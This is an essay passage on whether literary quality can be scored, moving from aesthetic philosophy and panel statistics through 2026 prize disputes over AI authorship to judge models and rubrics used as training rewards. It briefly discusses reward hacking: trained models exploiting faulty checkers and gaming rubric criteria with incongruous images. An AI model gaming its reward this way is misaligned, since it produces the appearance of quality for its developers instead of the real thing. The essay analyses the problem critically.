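Sibley's example of a man without taste closely resembles a scoring program. The man hides his lack of taste by observing what other people call delicate and working out rules from it. He often says the right thing, but he is guessing, and a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any time. His guesses might be adequate as a reward at first, but training would then find the changes that ruin them, as it found the chosen word in the experiments with faulty checkers.

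However, the argument doesn't rule out a machine that predicts which poems people find moving. Sibley accepts that a poem's qualities depend on its words, so there may well be a pattern connecting the two, even if nobody can state it as a list of conditions. A large model might learn much of that pattern from examples. Its score would then be a prediction of what perceptive readers will say, and anyone checking a doubtful prediction would have to ask those readers.

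### Are there any principles of criticism?

Critics give reasons for their verdicts, and a reason seems to need a general principle behind it. If a poem is bad because its images don't fit together, the same fault should presumably count against any poem. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended such principles, arguing that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour. As Peters describes the reasoning this implies, the critic starts from a general standard that certain qualities add to a work's value, shows that the work has them, and draws the verdict from these premises. She notes that Sibley and several other philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s disputed this picture.

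Sibley and Beardsley disagree less than they seem to, because they address different steps in judging a poem. Sibley's argument is about the step from countable features, such as rhymes, to aesthetic qualities, such as unity. Beardsley's principles are about the step from those qualities to the judgement that the poem is good, which Sibley explicitly left for another occasion. They could both be right, if unity always makes a poem better but no count of features can establish that a poem has unity.

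In a later paper, Sibley also accepted general reasons for aesthetic judgements, although *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010) points out that his account of how they behave differs from Beardsley's. James Shelley (2004), in an abstract listed by PhilArchive, argues that critics can appeal to general reasons without appealing to general principles. For example, wit is generally a merit in a poem, but it would spoil the sonnet about the two plates. Wit is therefore a good reason to praise many poems, even though making a poem wittier doesn't always make it better.

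Even with principles for what makes a poem good, a critic would still have to decide whether more unity in one poem outweighs more intensity in another. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley's argument and concludes that aesthetic qualities have no common measure, even in very similar works, so comparative verdicts have no rational basis. This goes too far when one poem is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, which is probably how most people think of Milton and Ogilby. The argument is much harder to answer when two good poems have different strengths. Anyone who gives unity 40 points and intensity 60 has chosen how much each counts, and the poems don't determine what those weights should be.

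### Disagreement without a mistake

Relativists about taste think it is wrong to look for one right answer, because whether a poem is beautiful depends on a standard of taste, and people have different standards. If Maria finds a poem beautiful and Tom finds it sentimental, each may be right by their own standard. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, because the two contradict each other but neither has made a mistake.

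The relativist has to say that Maria and Tom are making opposite claims about the same poem, and that the truth of each claim varies with the standard someone uses to assess it. If "beautiful" meant "beautiful to me", Maria and Tom would be describing themselves, like two people who give different birthdays, and there would be no disagreement to explain. The relativist also has to say more than that taste depends on a person's experience because, as Kölbel (2020) points out, many ordinary judgements about the world rest on experience too, and nobody treats those as matters of taste.

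Even if Maria believes that Tom has made no mistake, she might argue with him in the hope of changing his taste or pointing out something he missed. Relativism can also explain why some verdicts, such as that Ogilby is better than Milton, seem absurd. Nearly everybody's standard puts Milton higher, and people can be wrong by their own standards. If Tom called the poem sentimental because he missed its irony, he may well agree later that he misjudged it. But the relativist can't say that a person who reads carefully and still prefers Ogilby is wrong, except by other people's standards, and Hume would have found that hard to accept.

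Some experienced judges hold a mixed view. In The Georgia Review's *Against Winning*, a poetry critic who has helped run a book prize writes that there is no background-neutral way to evaluate literature, and no best book of poetry in the way that there is a tallest building. The critic also writes that some poems each year have power and beauty. These views are consistent, because a person can think that some poems are better than others without believing in a complete ranking with one poem at the top.

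These positions have different consequences for the three senses of "objective":

| Position | Is the winner determinate? | Is it independent of judges? | What would make a score valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Yes for very unequal poems, not always for good ones of different kinds | It doesn't depend on any one person's taste, but it does depend on human feeling | Agreement with the joint verdict of good critics |
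| Kant | No rule or proof can fix one | Readers have to judge for themselves, though they claim everyone's agreement | No score can prove beauty, and votes can only raise doubts |
| Sibley | Not by any rule about countable features | No, someone with taste has to perceive the qualities | Agreement with perceptive readers, case by case |
| General principles | Yes, if one poem is at least as good in every respect and better in some | The principles may be, but applying them takes taste | Correct judgements of unity and similar qualities, with agreed weights |
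| Relativism | Yes, once someone specifies whose standard to use | No | A match with that person's or group's taste |

None of them gives every pair of poems a determinate winner that doesn't depend on the judge. Most give some role to readers' judgements, so it matters how much readers agree.

### What readers said about unsigned poems

In the 1920s the English critic I. A. Richards gave his audiences at Cambridge, mostly students of English, printed sheets of poems without the poets' names. The audience had about a week to read each set and write down whatever they thought. His book *Practical Criticism* (1929) prints thirteen of the poems with long extracts from the comments.

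The students disagreed widely. Many dismissed poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins, and praised verse by writers hardly anyone reads now. The sheets didn't name the poets, so the students couldn't base their opinions on a poet's reputation. Their disagreement suggests that reputation accounts for some of the usual agreement about great poets.

Richards found faults in how the students read, and did not conclude that taste is arbitrary. Many had failed to make out the plain sense of a poem. Others reacted to a private memory stirred up by a line, or gave a ready-made response to a subject such as death or home. Some assumed that a good poem must have perfect rhymes. Hume would have recognized these faults as prejudice, lack of good sense and lack of practice. If Richards was right, much of the disagreement was about what the poems said, and better reading would reduce it. But he didn't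 have the same students read the poems again after training, so the experiment can't show how much disagreement would have remained.

The critic Terry Eagleton later complained instead that the students agreed too much. They had similar backgrounds and shared many assumptions about what a poem should do. A more varied group might have disagreed even more.

### How a panel can be steadier than its members

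Richards collected comments, which are hard to compare, whereas psychologists who study creativity usually collect numerical ratings. Their standard method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the American psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a field, who for poems might be poets, editors or teachers of writing, rate a set of works independently. The researchers don't train them or tell them what creativity is, so each uses their own idea of it. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, explain that the technique avoids the dispute about how to define creativity by accepting that judgements of it are subjective and taking no position on the criteria. The technique resembles Hume's joint verdict, except that the experts don't have to agree, because the researchers average their ratings.

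The technique measures creativity rather than beauty, and experts' ratings of creativity differ from their ratings of technical skill. But it provides the best evidence on whether panels can assess writing consistently. Researchers measure how consistent a panel is with a reliability coefficient, which is normally between 0 and 1. For expert panels it is usually above 0.70 and often above 0.90, which seems too high for a subject on which people are expected to disagree.

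A small invented example shows what the number means. Three judges each rank four poems, giving 4 to the best and 1 to the worst:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Poem B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Poem C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Poem D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

No two judges produce the same order, and they disagree about both the best poem and the worst. The correlation between two judges is 1 if their rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here the three correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the average, r, is about 0.47. The reliability R of the totals from k judges is

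$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

which comes to 0.72. This estimates how closely the totals would correlate with those from another panel of three similar judges. With ten judges who agreed no better than these, the reliability would be 0.90.

The average is steadier because whatever the judges have in common adds up, while their individual preferences partly cancel out. Even if r is only 0.3, the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.81. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two such judges would agree on which of two randomly chosen poems was better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two panels of ten would agree about 80% of the time. A panel can therefore have a reliability of 0.81 even when its members disagree a great deal.

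High reliability does not make the ratings valid, since ten people who rated each poem by counting its letters would have a perfect reliability of 1.

The coefficient also depends on which poems the judges read. Suppose the variance in a judge's ratings consists of 3 units from quality as the judges generally see it and 7 from the judge's own preferences, which makes r equal to 0.3. Averaging ten judges' ratings reduces the second part to 0.7, so the reliability is 3/3.7, or 0.81. If the poems are all of similar quality and the shared part falls from 3 units to 0.3, the same ten judges have a reliability of only 0.30, and it would take a hundred judges to get back to 0.81. This calculation illustrates Hume's point about Milton and Ogilby. It also shows a problem for self-play, where the two poems would usually be similar in quality because they come from equally strong copies of one model.

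### Experts, other readers and private taste

Two reliable panels may still disagree with each other. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, asked experts and nonexperts to rate the same poems. Members of each group tended to agree among themselves, but the two groups' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. For short stories by students, the correlation was 0.71. *Rater-Domain Interactions in the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009) also reports that novices agree with experts more on fiction than on poetry. Perhaps this is because almost everyone has had practice with stories, while few people read much poetry.

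Practice seems to matter. When gifted young writers rated a set of stories and 28 poems, their ratings correlated strongly with those of experts. That fits Hume's claim that practice and comparison improve taste, but the correlation would also appear if people who join the world of creative writing simply learn what its members admire. Either way, whoever chooses the panel largely determines which poems win, so a designer who uses readers' ratings to reward a model has to specify who the readers are.

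Averages also hide the differences between individuals. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Amy Belfi, Edward Vessel and Gabrielle Starr (2018) had more than 400 people read haiku and sonnets and rate how vivid the imagery was, how positive or negative the poem felt, how stirring it was, and how much it appealed to them. Vividness was the best predictor of appeal, but people differed a lot over which poems they liked. They seem to share something like a principle of criticism, that vivid imagery is good, but disagree about which poems have it, much as Hume said they do about elegance. The correlation doesn't prove that vividness makes people like a poem, since they may call it vivid because they enjoyed it.

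Vessel and colleagues have found that people agree more about the attractiveness of faces and landscapes than about that of buildings and paintings. Poems are also products of culture, and readers bring different memories and educations to them, so we would expect low agreement about poems too.

A panel's reliability coefficient doesn't show how much of the disagreement between readers is carelessness and how much is settled personal taste. Researchers can find out by asking the same people to rate the same poems again later. Suppose a reader's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, while different readers' ratings correlate at 0.3. About 30% of the variance is then shared taste, 50% is stable private taste, and 20% is noise. Averaging the ratings removes the private taste along with the noise. For Hume, some of what this removes is bad judgement, and some is the innocent difference between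 a reader who loves Ovid and one who loves Horace. Rewarding a model with the average gives it no incentive to write for either of them, and it may do best with poems that every reader quite likes but wouldn't learn by heart.

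## Contests and votes: naming a winner where no rule defines one

A poetry prize has to be awarded to somebody, and an Olympic skating panel has to decide the gold medal within minutes, whether or not taste is objective. Institutions pick a winner by applying a procedure, such as a vote or an average, to people's opinions. If the procedure includes a rule for ties, it determines a single winner. How much the result is worth depends on who the judges are and, less obviously, on how their opinions are combined.

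### Figure skating before and after 2004

Figure skating judges used to mark every performance out of 6.0, once for technical merit and once for presentation. Officials used these marks only to work out how each judge ranked the skaters, then combined the rankings into a result.

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, this system gave the gold medal in pairs skating to the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze. Five of the nine judges put them ahead of the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, who had made no obvious mistakes. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then told officials that the head of the French skating federation had pressed her to favour the Russians, supposedly in return for help for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew this claim and said she had honestly preferred the Russians. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs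 the sport, suspended her and the federation's head for three years, and the Canadians received gold medals too. The ISU could punish misconduct by a judge, but it had no way to show that her verdict was wrong.

The women's event, ten days later, exposed a fault in the scoring system that involved no misconduct. A skater's total was half her placing in the short programme plus her placing in the free skate, and the lowest total won. Before the last skater, Irina Slutskaya, performed, Michelle Kwan was first in the short programme and second in the free skate, for a total of 2.5. Sarah Hughes was fourth and first, for a total of 3.0. Slutskaya then came second in the free skate, which moved Kwan down to third in that segment and raised her total to 3.5. Hughes and Slutskaya tied at 3.0, and Hughes won because she had placed higher in the free skate. Slutskaya's performance therefore put Hughes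 ahead of Kwan, although both had finished skating and no judge had changed their mind about either of them.

The ISU replaced the 6.0 system in 2004. Under the new system, technical specialists identify each jump and spin, and a published table gives its base value. The judges grade how well the skater performed it, now on a scale from −5 to +5, and separately mark broader qualities such as composition. A computer drops the highest and lowest marks, averages the rest and adds up the total. A skater's points no longer depend on how the others place, so the reversal between Kwan and Hughes couldn't happen in the same way.

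But skaters now knew how many points each element was worth. Jumps in the second half of a programme earned a 10% bonus, because they are harder on tired legs. At the 2018 Olympics, Alina Zagitova won the women's title with a free skate that had all its jumps in the second half. This was within the rules and extremely difficult, but critics complained that it unbalanced the programme. The bonus was meant to reward stamina, but it had changed how programmes were arranged. The ISU then limited it in the free skate to the last three jumping passes, much as the Prussians kept revising their war game.

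The judges may have changed less. Along with the new scoring, the ISU stopped publishing which judge had given which mark, so that nobody could check whether a judge had kept a corrupt bargain. This also hid biased judges from journalists and the public. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014) found that the advantage skaters gained from having a judge from their own country on the panel grew slightly after the reforms. The ISU changed several things at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. It abandoned anonymity in 2016.

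### What a poetry prize finds out

Stephanie Burt, a poet and critic who teaches at Harvard, writes in her Georgia Review essay *Against Winning* that small changes to the rules of gymnastics, which is also judged, can change almost everything. Poetry prizes have few rules to change, so the choice of judges matters more.

Ingrid Jendrzejewski, the sole judge of a prose poetry competition, wrote in her report on The Prose Poem's *2026 Spring/Summer Results* (2026) that another judge, or another time, might well have produced "radically different" results. She also found something to admire in every poem on the longlist. That is what one would expect if the early rounds had removed the weak poems and left her to choose among good ones of different kinds. A panel's verdicts are least reliable for choices of this sort.

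Burt gives an extreme example of two qualified judges disagreeing. The poet Adrienne Rich edited the 1996 volume of the annual *Best American Poetry* and declared that her choices were not the best by any universal standard. Two years later, the critic Harold Bloom chose a "best of the best" from the series and included none of the poems Rich had selected. Bloom left them out to make a point, so the example is weak evidence of how often experts disagree unintentionally. But it does show that the choice of editor can determine whether a whole volume is excluded.

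The history of prizes raises the same difficulty. By Burt's count, one poet of colour won the Pulitzer Prize for poetry in the ten years from 1991, one in the next ten and five in the ten after that. The numbers for the National Book Award were two, two and six. Burt welcomes the change. She thinks a case can be made both that writers of colour now write the best books and that nobody can judge books independently of background. Nobody can tell from these numbers which explanation is right, because both the books and the committees changed.

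A prize can be useful even if the winner isn't the best book, because it brings attention to work that readers might otherwise miss. The choice of winner matters more in training, because the model learns from it even when the choice between two good poems is arbitrary, and it also learns any consistent bias in the choices.

### When the votes go round in a circle

Adding judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but it creates a difficulty that a single ranking can't have. Suppose three judges rank three poems:

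| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

A chairman could still get a winner by holding two votes in turn. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. Each order produces a definite winner, but the chairman decides which one by choosing the order.

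In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent order whatever the voters' rankings are, rank one option above another if every voter does, let the order of two options depend only on how voters rank those two, and not simply copy one voter's ranking. The 6.0 system broke the third condition when Slutskaya's skate reversed the order of Kwan and Hughes. Points can avoid this limit because they give more information than rankings, but only if one judge's 8 means much the same as another's.

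Circles, in which majorities prefer poem A to B, B to C, and C to A, needn't be common. If three judges each ranked three poems at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6% of the time. Shared taste makes circles rarer, while adding more poems gives them more chances to appear.

### What a single score leaves out

Developers who collect votes on pairs of texts usually turn them into one score per text. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which also underlies many reward models. It gives each poem i a score s and assumes that the chance of i beating j is

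$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

Two poems with equal scores have an even chance of winning a vote between them, and a poem that leads by 1 has a chance of about 73%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, each poem's predicted number of votes equals the number it received.

In the example, A gets two of three votes against B and one of three against C, for a total of three out of six. B and C also get three out of six. Only equal scores predict those totals. The model therefore rates the poems as equally good and predicts a tie in every pair, although one poem won each pair by two votes to one. Judges who tossed coins would, on average, produce the same scores. A reward based on these scores would not push the model being trained toward writing like any of the three poems.

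Most real votes contain some agreement and some circling. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a theorem that separates them. A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same options, and zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. A contest in which two copies of a model each write a poem and readers vote is such a game, provided that the order of the poems doesn't affect the votes. Let φ(i, j) be the margin by which poem i beats poem j, meaning i's share of the votes minus j's. Let f(i) be i's average margin against all n poems, counting a margin of zero against itself. Then

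$$\varphi(i,j) = \big[f(i)-f(j)\big] + c(i,j), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} c(i,j) = 0$$

The part in brackets is transitive. It ranks the poems from top to bottom, and a poem that beats another also beats every poem ranked below that one. The remainder, c, is cyclic, so a poem's gains from it against some opponents equal its losses against others. Every margin counts once for one poem and once against another, so f averages zero over all the poems. Averaging f(i) − f(j) over every opponent j therefore gives f(i), which is i's whole average margin, so c must average zero for each poem.

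Suppose A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. The margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the average margins are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The ranking part predicts that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.2. The actual margins differ from these predictions by 0.3 in each pair, in favor of A over B, B over C and C over A. So the votes contain a ranking with A at the top and a larger circle.

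This matters for self-play because a model usually trains against a recent copy of itself. A model that wrote poems like C could learn to write like B and win 70% of the votes against its previous version. It could then learn to write like A and win 70% again, then return to writing like C and win 55%. Each version would beat the last, so a chart of win rates would show steady success, but the model would be back where it started. This couldn't happen in a purely transitive game.

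Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train against a population of different players. With the three poems, to avoid losing on average, a model would write like A and like C four times in nine each, and like B once in nine. That mix may suit poetry better than most games, since readers might welcome a model that can write in several ways. But the proportions depend entirely on the margins and don't imply that C is a better poem than B. Even the "skill" in the transitive part is only a poem's average popularity against the others in the pool, so adding many poems like B would raise A's score.

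Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in many games of skill the cycles are widest among middling players and shrink towards the top. Experts at noughts and crosses, for instance, play much alike. Poetry may well be different, because if Hume was right about innocent differences between readers of good poems, the cycles could be widest among the best poems.

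### Readers who like the machine's poem

The method of counting matters less if different groups of readers want different things. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the styles of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it produced. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

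In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. They gave the AI poems higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers rated a poem lower when told that a machine had written it, whether or not that was true. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and took this liking as a sign that a human had written them. Most of the participants rarely read poetry. ChatGPT 3.5 is very old by the standards of the field, so the results are better evidence about readers than about what models can now write.

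To learn whether training changes readers' verdicts, researchers have to show the same texts to trained and untrained readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this for prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes, the usual American training for authors, to write short passages in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, and gave language models the same task. Readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing their source.

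*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the 28 expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models were given only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passage 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI's writing in both cases.

With the first set of models, the winner depended on whose votes counted. If each of the 159 judges had cast one vote, the lay readers would have had 82% of the votes and could have decided the winner without the experts. The two groups agreed on the second set, but the task was narrow. The experiment used no poems, and a short imitation of a famous author doesn't test whether a writer can plan a story or find their own style.

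### Two disputed prizes in 2026

Literary prizes usually rely on experienced readers, and in 2026 several had to defend their choices. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts unpublished stories from across the Commonwealth. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and then five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. Jamir Nazir, a retired civil servant from Trinidad, won the Caribbean prize for "The Serpent in the Grove".

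Readers made the allegation after the magazine *Granta* published the winners in May. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted that it "looks like a 100% AI generated story" had won. Others pointed to the story's sentence constructions.

The detector results came from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It rated Nazir's story and one by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as entirely AI-generated, and one by Sharon Aruparayil of India as partly AI-generated, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026). A Pangram scientist also tested all 75 regional winners since 2012. The program flagged none from before 2025, according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026).

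Nazir and Aruparayil denied the allegations. Nazir said that a chronic illness makes it hard for him to sit at a desk, so he dictates almost everything into his phone. On 19 May, Razmi Farook (2026), director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI.

On 22 June, the foundation announced that it had interviewed the regional winners, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and was satisfied that AI had not written the stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). It said it had not used AI detectors, partly because of concerns about uploading unpublished work without consent. Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the foundation, which later postponed opening the next competition until January 2027 to review its safeguards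 (The Lagos Review, 2026, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*).

The second dispute concerned the Caine Prize for African Writing, which Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won in October for "The Blue Fighter", about a father obsessed with exotic fish. Days later Vauhini Vara alleged in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be AI-generated. The AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it, and the magazine said it had rated all 25 previous winners' stories as human. Vara also thought Kundizeza's style had changed radically, according to allAfrica's *Prix Caine* (2026). Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work.

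On 11 November the trustees confirmed the award, saying in a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page that they had found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story. They had interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent forensic investigator had analysed the data in four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of work. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports a third case, in which the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from the longlist, although he too denied using AI.

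### How far to trust the detector

Pangram's makers say that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If that rate applied here and errors were independent, the chance of it flagging three of five human-written stories would be about one in a hundred billion. But errors caused by a shared style would not be independent. If Pangram mistook a polished, metaphorical style for AI writing and the judges liked that style, its false positives would be concentrated among the winners. Earlier winners were not flagged, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because fashions in prose change.

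Some writers may also face more suspicion than others. Kundizeza observed that nearly every major accusation of this kind had targeted a non-white writer, according to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called it racism. NPR notes that a 2023 Stanford study found many detectors biased against people writing in a second language, but that most studies of Pangram have not found this bias. Passing a detector is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that detectors flagged 97% of passages from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from models trained on an author's books.

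The reviews instead examined how the stories were written. Drafts and timestamps are better evidence of a writer's process than sentence patterns are, though they can't rule out every use of AI. Both sides were at least arguing about a question of fact.

### The panel as a scorer

The drafts can't show whether the judges chose well. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) argues that the main fault of "The Serpent in the Grove" is that it reads like a chatbot's work, whoever wrote it, with wooden rhetoric and poor similes. Kevin Jared Hosein, who judged the prize in 2022, agreed that no human judge should have picked it, according to Repeating Islands' *Commonwealth short story winner accused of using AI* (2026). The chair of the 2026 panel, the novelist Louise Doughty, called it original, poetic and deeply moving, as quoted in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth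 Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). One judge praised its voice for restraint, nearly the opposite of what its critics heard. These are all experienced readers, and at least seven people had read each winning story before it won. Learning who wrote the story would not change any of their verdicts unless knowing the author had influenced how they read.

Interviewed by Hodžić in *He won a major short story prize*, Nazir said he had told his wife he would win, because he had studied earlier winners for patterns the judges seemed to reward and combined them with his own creativity. Writers have always done this, and it isn't improper. But one man could apparently learn something useful about a panel's taste by reading a few years of winners. A model in training would get millions of verdicts from its panel, and would move towards whatever those verdicts had in common, good or bad.

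Changing the judges often would make their habits harder to exploit. It would also make the reward less consistent, since a poem that won under one panel might lose under the next, and this is a bigger problem for a training run than for a prize. Human judges also couldn't read enough. At seven readers per text and ten minutes per reading, a million stories would take more than 1.1 million hours, so developers who want verdicts on that scale have to use a machine judge.

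## Judge models and rubrics as the reward for writing

A language model can judge a story in seconds, so developers can collect millions of verdicts and use them as the reward in training. The model being trained learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. This improves the writing only if the judge's scores agree with those of good readers, and still agree after training has changed the texts.

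### Turning a preference into a number

A reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that converts its reading of a text into one number. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained several on pairs of short stories in which readers had preferred one story to the other. The model scores the two stories separately, and training makes this quantity smaller:

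$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here r is a story's score, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to the story that readers chose and 0.7 to the other. The chosen story's predicted chance of winning is then only 38%, so training raises its score and lowers the other's. If the chosen story already leads by 3, its predicted chance is 95% and training changes the scores little. After training, the model can score a new story without comparing it to another.

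A judge model can compare two stories without this training. The developer puts both in one prompt and asks which is better, often with reasons first. The answer may depend on which story came first, so Fein and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A developer can turn such comparisons into a reward by having the model in training write several stories for the same prompt and scoring each story by how many of the others it beats.

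### Scoring a four-line poem with a rubric

A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, give each criterion k a weight w and have a model mark it s = 0, 1 or 2. The score is the weighted average of the marks:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Imagine that the task is a four-line poem about a disused railway station, in lines of eight syllables with a stress on every second one, and with alternate lines rhyming. Poem A follows the instructions:

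> The station sleeps in silver light,
> And memories drift down the track.
> The echoes whisper through the night
> Of all the trains that won't come back.

Poem B mostly doesn't:

> They pulled the tracks up years ago.
> The clock still says ten to four.
> My father, passing, checks his watch
> and starts to hurry.

A judge might mark them like this:

| Item | Weight | Poem A | Poem B | What can check it |
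|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines | 1 | 2 | 2 | A program |
| Metre | 2 | 2 | 1 | A program with a pronouncing dictionary |
| Rhyme | 2 | 2 | 0 | A program with a pronouncing dictionary |
| Freshness of the images | 3 | 0 | 2 | Only a judge |
| Force of the ending | 2 | 1 | 2 | Only a judge |
| Weighted average | | 1.2 | 1.4 | |

Poem B wins, but only because this judge found silver light and whispering echoes stale. Another judge might think them fairly fresh and give poem A one mark for its images. Poem A would then score 1.5 and win. The weights matter too. If metre and rhyme each had a weight of 3, the original marks would give poem A 1.33 and poem B 1.25, so poem A would win.

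The rubric makes the disagreement easier to find, since a poet who objects to the result can point to the mark for freshness. But half of the score still depends on taste. If the designer removes the two items that depend on taste to make the score exact, poem A gets full marks, and a model trained on the remaining items gets no extra reward for writing anything better than poem A.

Even the rubric items for freshness and force can reward the wrong thing. A model could learn that judges call an image fresh when it joins two things that seldom appear together, and write that the station "hums like a lemon". This fits the wording of the criterion but not its purpose. A more detailed criterion might exclude such images, but it would also give the model more to imitate.

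### How often machine judges agree with readers

Early judge models could barely recognize good fiction. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which the scores that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 gave to stories had a correlation close to zero with experts' assessments. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Models did better in another study the survey describes, on psychological depth in stories, where their scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's, and a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

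LitBench has 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a prompt and others vote for the stories they like. Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues tried to remove other influences. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the later story got more votes. The winning story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

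The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular of two stories 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%, and even small ones beat Claude. These scores are far above chance, but they measure agreement with people who vote on Reddit stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline, which would spoil many good stories and nearly all elegies.

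Their second experiment is closer to what happens in training. They had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and scored the stories with the best reward model. Then 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. These readers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude did no better than chance.

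The reward model may be about as good as an ordinary reader, even though a gap of 16 points looks small for pairs containing the best and worst of 64 stories. The votes come from individuals, and two readers whose ratings correlate at 0.3 would agree only about 60% of the time. To check this, we would need to know how often the readers agreed with one another on the same pairs.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, removed more of the easy clues. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Language models wrote all the texts, and the researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Annotators with eight hours of training scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores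 differed by at least one point.

On these pairs, 14 judge models averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The best in English, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%. Four reward models that only output a number averaged 52.7%, though the English results for two of them are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Three other reward models write out their reasoning before choosing, and one of them scored 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be necessary for judging subjective quality.

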